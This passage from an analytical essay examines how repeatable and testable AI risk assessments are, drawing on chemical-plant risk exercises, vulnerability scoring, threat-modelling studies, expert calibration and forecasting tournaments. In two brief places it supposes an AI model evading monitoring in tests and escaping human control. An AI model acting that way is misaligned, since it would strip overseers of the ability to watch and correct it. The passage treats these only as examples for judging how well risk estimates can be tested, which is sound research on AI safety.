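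The organisers therefore fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change, for five of the eleven accidents.

| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
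| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Agreeing on what they were analysing removed most of the teams' disagreement about the pipes. It removed much less of their disagreement about the unloading arms, and on the truck's tank they ended up further apart than before. Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining differences are mostly one to two orders of magnitude and name the truck's unloading arm as the exception, but by their own figures the ship's arm and the truck's tank are exceptions too.

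The 14,000-fold difference came largely from one team. It estimated that the truck's arm would fail about once in 480 years, while the lowest estimate was about once in 6.7 million years. The team considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data covered only the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Without this team, the difference would have been a factor of 40. But trucks do sometimes drive off while still connected, and a team that guesses at such a cause may be nearer the truth than one that leaves it out for lack of data. ASSURANCE compared the teams with one another but had no known accident rate to check them against, so it could not determine which estimate was most accurate.

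The six teams agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on how likely each one was. In the first round, four teams ranked the ship's unloading arm as the most likely failure, and the other two chose pipes. Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. But when the teams recalculated, one raised its figure for the truck's tank more than 600-fold, which moved the accident from that team's least likely to its fourth most likely.

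The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident could happen, instead of using probabilities. By that measure, the truck's tank was among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Counting barriers leaves out how strong each one is. Rankings can agree even when teams disagree widely about the numbers, but the ASSURANCE rankings agreed only among teams that thought about likelihood in the same general way. This gives some support to the hope that teams building AI threat models will agree more about bottlenecks than about totals, provided that they share an approach.

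### How much depends on the definition

The organisers also rated how much each source of uncertainty contributed to the final risk. They ranked the definition of the scenario highest, above failure data and the computer models of how gas spreads. The "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank shows why, because the phrase allowed several readings. Some teams assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, others that the inner steel tank broke while the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof had gone.

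Phrases such as "significant uplift" and "large-scale attack" leave at least as much room for interpretation. Two teams asked about "an AI-assisted ransomware attack on a small firm" could differ on the size of the firm, on whether an attack succeeds when the data are encrypted or only when the victim pays, and on whether the attackers have an AI model without safeguards. If these differences made their totals differ a hundredfold, more data on AI capabilities would not resolve the disagreement.

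Some of the teams' disagreement disappeared when their results were applied to planning decisions. Planners often decide where people may build by drawing a line around the plant where a permanent resident would have a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident there. The five comparable analyses put this line at an average distance of between 820 and 1,676 metres, a difference of only a factor of two. A different standard, based on how far a lethal concentration would reach after one of the pressurised tanks burst, gave distances from 570 to 3,800 metres, a range that would be harder for a planner to use. All the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population found it above the Dutch limit, but the organisers had made agreement on this easy by inventing an unusually dense population near the plant.

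Lauridsen and colleagues cite an older finding that may matter most for AI risk models. In a European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team gave a range of error around its result, and these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. The teams had allowed for uncertainty in their data, but apparently not enough for the chance that another competent team would build the model differently. The ranges from an AI risk model's simulation have the same weakness, so a reader can't use them to judge how far another team's answer might lie from the published one.

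### Scoring the severity of software flaws

Cybersecurity has tests that are closer to AI, although they cover smaller tasks. The most widely used procedure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether a user must act first, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. The specification says that scoring should not depend on the individual or the organisation, which describes procedural objectivity without using the term.

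The CVSS formula always gives the same score for the same inputs, but assessors often choose different inputs. A flaw that lets a stranger take full control remotely, without any help from a user, scores 9.8, or critical. If the assessor decides that a user must first open a file, the score drops to 8.8, or high. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw. They disagreed about whether the flaw could be attacked over a network, whether a user had to take part, and whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. The properties of the scoring system explained the errors better than the assessors' experience or their knowledge of its documents did, so more training would probably not have solved the problem.

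Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating than they had the first time. Two assessors may disagree because they have different knowledge or standards, but these differences were between one person's own ratings. A team that interviews each expert only once for its risk model can't detect this kind of noise. The participants seemed aware of the inconsistency, since 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

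Choosing a different procedure can change the result even more than choosing a different assessor. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several systems for rating software flaws, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Between CVSS and each of the other systems, kappa was between −0.01 and 0.01. The systems do not all try to measure the same thing, so this doesn't show that any of them is unreliable. EPSS, for example, predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw, and they may ignore a severe one. But the comparison does show that readers learn little from "we followed an established scoring procedure" unless they know which procedure it was.

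*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to AIVSS, a relative of CVSS for AI systems. The team built a threat model of a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments, and used AIVSS to score the 48 threats they listed. They also ran a study with eight raters to test whether independent experts would reproduce their severity bands. Even perfect agreement would not show that another team would find the same threats or give them the same scores, because the raters judge threats that someone else has already found and described, and each band covers many scores.

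### Rebuilding a threat model

Finding the threats is harder to standardise. Between 2015 and 2016, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute gave teams of students and professionals the same two systems to analyse, a drone and an aircraft maintenance application. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) presents results from 53 teams. Thirteen used STRIDE, Microsoft's method, in which a team checks each part of a system against a list of threat types. Twenty-three used Security Cards, which prompt a team to brainstorm. Seventeen used Persona non Grata, in which a team invents particular attackers and works out what each would do.

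STRIDE has the most "cookbook" style of the three methods, in Mead's words, yet the teams that used it reported very different threats. The teams that used cards found the most types of threat between them, but their results also varied a lot. The teams that imagined particular attackers were the most consistent, and their method had the narrowest focus. None of the methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

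Consistency and coverage therefore don't always go together. A developer could make its threat modelling more repeatable by telling every team to consider the same three attackers, but the teams would then agree while missing the same threats. If the developer wanted to claim that its list of pathways was adequate, the added repeatability wouldn't make up for those omissions. Mead hoped to get both consistency and coverage by combining the brainstorming cards with the imagined attackers.

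Giving people a ready-made list of threats helps in a different way. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), four experts built a threat model of an AI platform for health data and identified 44 threats. Seven people with no security training then tried to recreate it using a software tool that already contained 96 threats, including all 44 of the experts'. In the experts' judgement, four of the seven, including a pharmacist, found all the relevant threats. But the tool meant that participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them. The experiment compared each participant with the experts and did not measure whether the participants agreed with one another. A catalogue of this kind could make results more repeatable for known attacks on AI systems, but it can't supply a pathway that its compilers never considered.

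Experts may not follow set procedures in the first place. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, watched twelve medical device security specialists look for threats in two invented products. The specialists switched strategies as they went rather than taking the steps in the order that published methods prescribe. They sometimes started from a countermeasure and worked back to the threat, and they drew heavily on personal experience. This may well be a good way to find threats, but if a developer's report says that its experts used a certain method, the method may describe only part of what they did.

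None of these studies covers the case that matters most here, in which two teams independently model the same route from an AI system to serious harm and then compare results. In their 2026 review of the field, Jackson and colleagues compare the design of SaferAI's method with that of their own Bayesian network, but not the results the two would give for the same scenario. They discuss the possibility that several groups might model the same scenario, but cite no example. Until someone publishes such a comparison, we won't know whether two AI risk models of the same attack would differ by a factor of 2 or of 14,000.

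### Does an audit trail make an assessment objective?

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that organisations score likelihood and impact largely by feel. They propose documented rules that break both down into specific criteria an assessor can observe. This should help where assessors can observe the same thing. For example, two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a company tested its model before release than on whether the risk is "medium". But someone still has to choose and weight the criteria, and agreement about the observations isn't evidence that those choices were good.

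*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses rules that a computer can execute, so the same inputs always give the same output. But many of the inputs are scores from 0 to 3 for how strong a security control is, and people have to assign them. In a small test, two assessors scored 30 controls from the same frozen set of evidence. They agreed exactly on 60% of the scores and came within one level of each other on 96.7%. Two people choosing at random on this four-level scale would agree exactly 25% of the time and come within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalises large differences. The assessors' agreement was respectable, but well short of what the word "deterministic" suggests.

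The assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a safeguard but the evidence did not show that anyone enforced it. For example, a project might say that it scans its code for vulnerabilities but have no automatic check that blocks unsafe code. One assessor could give credit for the stated practice while the other required proof that it was enforced. It took both an audit trail and a second assessor to find this ambiguity, and the people who wrote the rules can now specify whether a stated practice is enough.

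Most claims for documented methods support only the conclusion that others can trace an assessor's reasoning. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI, with standard scales, rules for classifying hazards and written records of assumptions, and call it "robust and defensible". One of them, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, is also the method's lead author. They mention no trial in which separate assessors applied it to the same system. The method's records would let a critic see how an assessor reached a rating, which is useful, but they don't show whether another assessor would have reached the same one.

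### The duty to model risk in the EU

The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act is a set of commitments that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign. For the most advanced models, it calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code does not settle which methods those are, and researchers have reached no consensus. Practitioners can disagree about what threat modelling is even for ordinary software, where people have practised it for decades. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed security staff at seven large organisations and found no agreement on what it is or what it involves.

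Two developers could both follow the Code in good faith and produce estimates that a regulator could not compare. One might calculate expected yearly damage from a chain of steps, while the other might rate the same danger as "moderate" on its own scale.

Regulators may have good reason to leave the method open for now. A regulator that prescribed one today would probably get consistent results, but it would be choosing among methods that nobody has tested against each other, and developers would have little reason to try anything better. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models with different structures, partly because differences between their results show which assumptions matter. But an open standard can stay open for a long time. Chemical safety regulators also required risk analyses before different methods gave consistent results, and the Commission then helped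 to pay for teams to analyse the same plant. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that any attempt to harmonise procedures should be based on such exercises. The Commission could fund similar exercises for one or two AI scenarios before it decides what "state of the art" means.

### What would make results more repeatable

The easiest improvement is to define scenarios exactly. Specifying a few facts about a pipe reduced the disagreement between teams from 20,000-fold to sixfold, and it took little more than another round of calculation. For an AI threat model, the definition should cover who the attackers are and what they can already do, which AI system they have and what safeguards it has, what counts as success, the time period, and which harms to include. The team can check the definition by asking an outsider to read it and describe the attack. If the description surprises the team, the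 definition needs more work.

Teams can also fix their protocol and publish it before they collect any answers. It would include the questions, the criteria for inviting experts, the number of rounds, the rule for combining answers and the grounds for excluding an answer. The truck's unloading arm shows why the last item matters. Once the results are in, a team may be tempted to drop the one estimate that makes everyone else look inconsistent, and it can usually find a plausible reason. If it publishes the grounds for exclusion first, it has to defend them before it knows whose estimate they will remove.

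An assumption log records what the team assumed for each number in the model, the evidence for it, and how confident the team was. Jackson and colleagues recommend one mainly so that modellers can tell which numbers to revise when new evidence arrives, but it is just as useful for comparing teams. The ASSURANCE organisers could explain the disagreement about pipes only because they could recover the lengths and hours each team had used. They also warn that it is hard to report assumptions completely, and the ones that cause trouble are often those that seemed too obvious to write down.

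Blind parallel teams would test all of this at once. Two or three teams would receive the same scenario and evidence and work without contact until each had submitted its result. They could work in stages, as the ASSURANCE teams did, first choosing their own steps and baseline and then all using the same ones. If the totals converged in the second stage, the earlier disagreement came from how the teams had built the model. If the totals still differed, the disagreement came from the estimates, and a third stage could give every team the same panel's answers to find out how much the method of combining them contributed. The organisers should decide beforehand how close the totals must be to count as agreement, since a factor of three may not matter for choosing between two safeguards but could determine whether a model crosses a damage threshold.

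The teams would also need somewhat independent sources. If they all take a failure rate from the same handbook, they will agree on it even if it is wrong.

Experts are scarce, so a full exercise with three separate panels would be hard to staff. Starting with the baseline is more practical, because a second team can rebuild it from public sources without a panel. SaferAI's estimate of the number of ransomware groups is a good candidate, because the expected damage is proportional to it. Two or three analysts who had not seen the figure could derive their own within a few weeks, and how much their answers differed would be the first direct evidence of how repeatable any part of an AI risk model is.

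## Can expert probabilities for unprecedented events be tested?

Two teams could independently estimate the same number of ransomware groups and both be wrong. Checking an estimate's accuracy requires comparing it with what happens. Ransomware attacks are common enough to allow this, but nobody has yet seen a pandemic that AI helped to cause. It is therefore less clear what could test a probability for such a pandemic, or even what that probability refers to.

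### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability can describe how often something happens. If criminals attempt 2,000 ransomware attacks on small firms in a year and 220 succeed, the success rate is 11%, whether or not anyone has counted. A probability can also describe how strongly someone believes something, given their evidence. A 1% chance that AI causes a pandemic by 2030 must be the second kind, because the period up to 2030 won't be repeated and so there is no rate to count.

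Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, explain that risk scientists often recommend such *subjective* probabilities when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. One way to give them a clear meaning is to compare them with familiar events. Someone who gives an event a probability between 25% and 50% considers it at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than heads in one toss. Wilson and her co-authors also want assessors to state how strong the knowledge behind a probability is. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a 1% estimate rests on thousands of observations or on a hunch.

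Many step probabilities in AI risk models are degrees of belief about frequencies that nobody can yet measure. For example, SaferAI's experts had to estimate what share of break-in attempts would succeed if criminals used an imagined AI system.

One event can't refute someone's degree of belief unless they were certain. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, they may have been wrong, or an unlikely event may have occurred. A large set of such beliefs is easier to test.

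### How to score a forecaster

Suppose Ana gives each of ten events a 20% chance, and two of them happen. Her forecasts match the frequency, but this is weak evidence that she is well calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly two events out of ten only about 30% of the time. Her forecasts also don't indicate which two events to expect. Ben's forecasts are much more useful, because he gave 80% to each of the two events that happened and 5% to each of the others.

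A scoring rule rewards both qualities. The Brier score takes the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the results, so a lower score is better. Ana's squared gaps are 0.64 twice and 0.04 eight times, which average 0.16. Ben's average is 0.01. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Ana believes an event has a 20% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for answering 20%, 0.17 for answering 10%, and 0.20 for answering 40%. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If Ana gave an event a 1% chance and it happened, her penalty would be 4.6, and if she gave it zero, her penalty would be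 infinite. The worst possible Brier penalty is 1, so the two rules treat overconfidence about rare events very differently.

### Cooke's test questions

In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke developed a way to score experts before anyone relies on them. In his *classical model*, each expert answers the questions of interest and some test questions, usually about ten, from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

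For each quantity, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that measures how far an expert departs from this pattern over *N* questions:

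T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p).

Here *p* is the share of answers that should fall in each of the four ranges, *s* is the share that did, and the sum runs over the ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. A score near 1 is good. If the score is below 0.05, a statistician would ordinarily reject the claim that the expert is calibrated.

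Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss the truth on 8 of 20 questions, four times on each side, and the other 12 true values split evenly above and below the expert's middle estimates. *T* is about 12.4 and the calibration score is 0.006. If the expert had answered only ten questions, with misses in the same proportions, the score would be 0.10 and the expert would pass.

The second score, for information, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. Without it, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight in the panel is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and falls to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration affects the weights more because it varies much more than information does. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.006 and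 2, the first gets 98% of their combined weight, even though the second gave much narrower ranges.

In the magazine Resources, Cooke describes a panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness. One test question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, and the average of the experts' best guesses was more than 500. Combining their full distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286, but with a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. Cooke's weights gave a median of 230 and a range of 60 to 350. He chose the example because it shows the method working well, so the improvement should not be taken as typical.

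### Do the weights help on new questions?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. They were answering questions about their own fields, which is a reason to be wary of any untested panel.

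The team then checked whether weights based on some questions improved the panel's answers to others. They calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each study, scored the weighted panel on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. In 42 of the 49 studies, performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. The gain came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted panels were slightly worse calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.

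To test whether the differences between experts were only luck, Cooke and his co-authors shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

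This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, but weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts' weights ranged from zero to one depending on which 13 questions were used. Calleo found something similar in simulations. Weighting every expert by performance reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Adding a cut-off chosen to make the panel look best gave one or two experts nearly all the weight and mostly eliminated the advantage.

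Critics also doubt that ten questions are enough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements.

Even a long list of questions may provide less evidence than it seems to. The calibration test assumes that the questions are independent, but organisers often ask for the same kind of quantity in several regions or years. If one surprise affects them all, a well-calibrated expert can miss many at once. Calleo re-examined a study of political violence whose 21 questions covered terrorist attacks and conflicts across eight regions, and estimated that they provided as much evidence as about 11 independent questions, or 8 to 15 under other reasonable assumptions. All the experts who answered every question still looked poorly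 calibrated after the correction. But if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones would.

SaferAI's panel did not use test questions in this way. Murray and colleagues describe giving experts simple calibration exercises as practice. Giving the nine experts equal weight was defensible, but it leaves readers with no evidence of how often the experts' 90% ranges contain the truth. Averaging best guesses isn't a safe substitute. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke finds that extreme errors are so common among experts that the average may not stabilize as more experts join.

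### Which test questions would be relevant to an AI catastrophe?

Cooke suggests treating an expert's estimate as a stand-in for a measurement that is possible in principle but impractical. Organisers can then look for similar measurements that someone has already made but not published. They could ask the ransomware panel what share of victims paid last quarter, how many days criminals took to exploit a newly announced flaw, or how far an unreleased AI model got in a simulated network. For a biological threat model, they could use the unpublished results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI.

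Questions like these test most of the knowledge behind a ransomware estimate but less of the knowledge behind a pandemic estimate, because the trial can't show how many people want to cause a pandemic or what they would do after an early failure. For loss of control, organisers could ask how often a new AI model evades monitoring in a test, but an expert could predict that accurately without knowing whether a much more capable system would escape human control.

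A good set of questions would therefore cover intentions, technical steps, defences and damage separately. That would also help with Calleo's problem, because if all the questions were about benchmark scores, one unexpected jump in AI capabilities would make cautious experts look badly calibrated and enthusiasts look well calibrated.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, helped to organise a tournament on existential risk the same year.

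### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease for four stages of forecasting and discussion, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers designed incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The participants mostly failed to persuade one another about the long-run risks, but the tournament also included short-run questions that could be scored.

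By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

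| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the chance of seeing all four would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the participants made one large mistake about the pace of progress rather than four separate ones. That mistake is still serious for anyone who wants to use such forecasts in a threat model, because the pace of progress affects nearly every step.

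The forecasters were too cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost about $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

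That result partly reflects the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules predict both well. AI risk modellers can still use such rules as an easy test of an expert panel. If the panel's estimates of next year's attacks are no more accurate than a continued trend line, the panel has not yet shown that its expertise adds anything to that step.

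The domain experts gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. The tournament's AI experts also gave a much higher median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, 3% against the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the institute found that, among individual participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. One estimate may still be more credible than the other, but the accuracy scores so far don't help in choosing between them.

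### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks several hundred experts and superforecasters about AI. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

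It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians checked the proof by computer the next day. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, remarked that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

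The question also shows how easily wording can spoil a test. Many of the panellists who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever happened in mathematics. A panellist could therefore have given an accurate forecast because of the prize rules while misjudging progress in mathematics. Others argued about how much help counts as "substantial".

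A later question used a clearer measure: the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

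Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises a separate exercise for 2025, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Raising every number would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened the one about public concern, so risk modellers can't correct their experts that way.

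These exercises mostly scored forecasts of what AI can do, not the harm it causes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer set of LEAP questions that covers losses from cybercrime and smaller-scale harm caused by AI, alongside the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Once some of the questions about smaller harms have answers, researchers can check whether the people who predicted those harms well gave different probabilities of catastrophe than the other forecasters.

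### How long a quiet record takes to settle anything

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe had a 99% chance of happening if the first is right and a 99.9% chance if the second is right. It therefore favours the second expert, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.990, or about 1.009. After *n* quiet years the factor is

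(0.999 / 0.990)ⁿ,

which reaches ten when *n* = ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.990), or about 254 years. Someone who began by thinking the two experts equally likely to be right would have to wait that long to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which nobody expects of a technology that changes every few months.

Larger risks are easier to rule out. About 24 years without a catastrophe would favour an annual risk estimate of 1% over one of 10% by ten to one. A single catastrophe would favour the 1% estimate over the 0.1% estimate by the same ratio, but that evidence would come too late to help the victims.

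The wait is long because each year supplies only one trial. The same calculation gives a shorter wait when there are many trials. If one expert thinks that 30% of break-in attempts succeed, another thinks 40%, and the truth is 30%, it takes a little over 100 observed attempts on average for the evidence to favour the first expert by ten to one. In SaferAI's baseline, about ten groups make 200 attempts each per year, so that many attempts would occur in about three weeks. But they are hard to observe, since victims may not notice a failed attack and may not report a successful one.

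### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI should play no part in public policy. They start from the principle that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability is not a sufficient justification by itself, so anyone who offers one as grounds for, say, restricting open AI models must be able to explain what supports it.

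They consider three possible supports for such probabilities. The first is experience of similar events, which insurers use to estimate the risk of a car accident. No such set of events exists for human extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is a reliable theory. No one has ever observed a huge asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and government.

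The remaining support for these probabilities is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that ordinary scoring would not expose someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. The difference is hard to detect because a 1% forecast for an event that doesn't happen is penalized by only 0.0001 on the Brier scale.

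This last calculation proves less than they claim, because it uses a mixture in which only one question in a hundred falls below 1%, and the results of the other 99 obscure the difference. If the organisers asked only about events that one forecaster puts at 1% and the other at one in a million, and none of about 230 independent events happened, the results would favour the lower figure by ten to one. A test could therefore detect exaggeration of small risks in principle, given enough unrelated questions about rare events. It couldn't show whether a person who is careful about volcanoes and dam failures is equally careful about AI. This doubt about whether skill carries over is the strongest part of the argument, and the tournament's results since then fit it well, because even accuracy on short-run questions didn't indicate who was right about the long run.

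Narayanan and Kapoor accept some uses of forecasting. They think that past success in predicting clear AI milestones is evidence of future success, and they allow that companies may find extinction forecasts useful. For public policy, they recommend measures that make sense across a range of possible risks and would help even if the extinction risk were negligible.

### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

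The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. On expected costs alone, the rule is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.1%:

break-even probability = cost of the rule / damage it would prevent.

Legislators who reject the rule as too expensive are acting as if the chance were lower, and those who accept it as if it were higher. If they state their probabilities, others can ask for their reasons and later hold them to account. If they only call the chance "negligible", their claim is as hard to dispute as the "significant" in developers' thresholds.

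Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This claim is open to an objection from a reader who commented on their essay. The reader asked how they could be confident of it if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

The reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't make the probabilities more accurate. The legislator's vote shows only whether they put the probability of a disaster above or below 0.1%, and it would take 254 years without a disaster to settle whether 1% or 0.1% is right. Some decisions also don't rest on expected cost. A legislator might reject the rule because it is unfair to small companies, and that vote would imply nothing about the chance of a disaster.

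Another reader argued that both sides face a problem because forecasts about AI have no clear baseline. The probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes is well defined, but "if nobody intervenes" is hard to define for AI because making a system controllable is also part of making it a good product. A forecaster who gives a low probability of extinction may therefore think that the danger is small, or may expect governments to respond well to a large one. In the second case, a minister who took the low number as a reason not to respond would have misunderstood it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a separate probability for each policy, although each forecast then depends on a policy that may never be adopted.

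### Which claims the objection affects

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument most weakens estimates of total risk from unprecedented events. It applies equally to the probability of a single step if that step is unprecedented, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. It is much weaker against estimates of the chance that a phishing email succeeds or that a firm pays a ransom, because these events happen every day and provide many similar cases. An estimate of total ransomware risk falls in between, since it rests partly on counts of past incidents and partly on guesses about what better AI would change.

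The argument doesn't affect possibility claims, which need no probability. Many bottleneck claims are also unaffected, because experts who can't say how likely an attack is may still have good evidence that acquiring the materials is harder than finding the instructions. On adequacy, the essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a risk assessment must include its own chance of error. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. A list of pathways has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how much danger lies in the pathways it omits.

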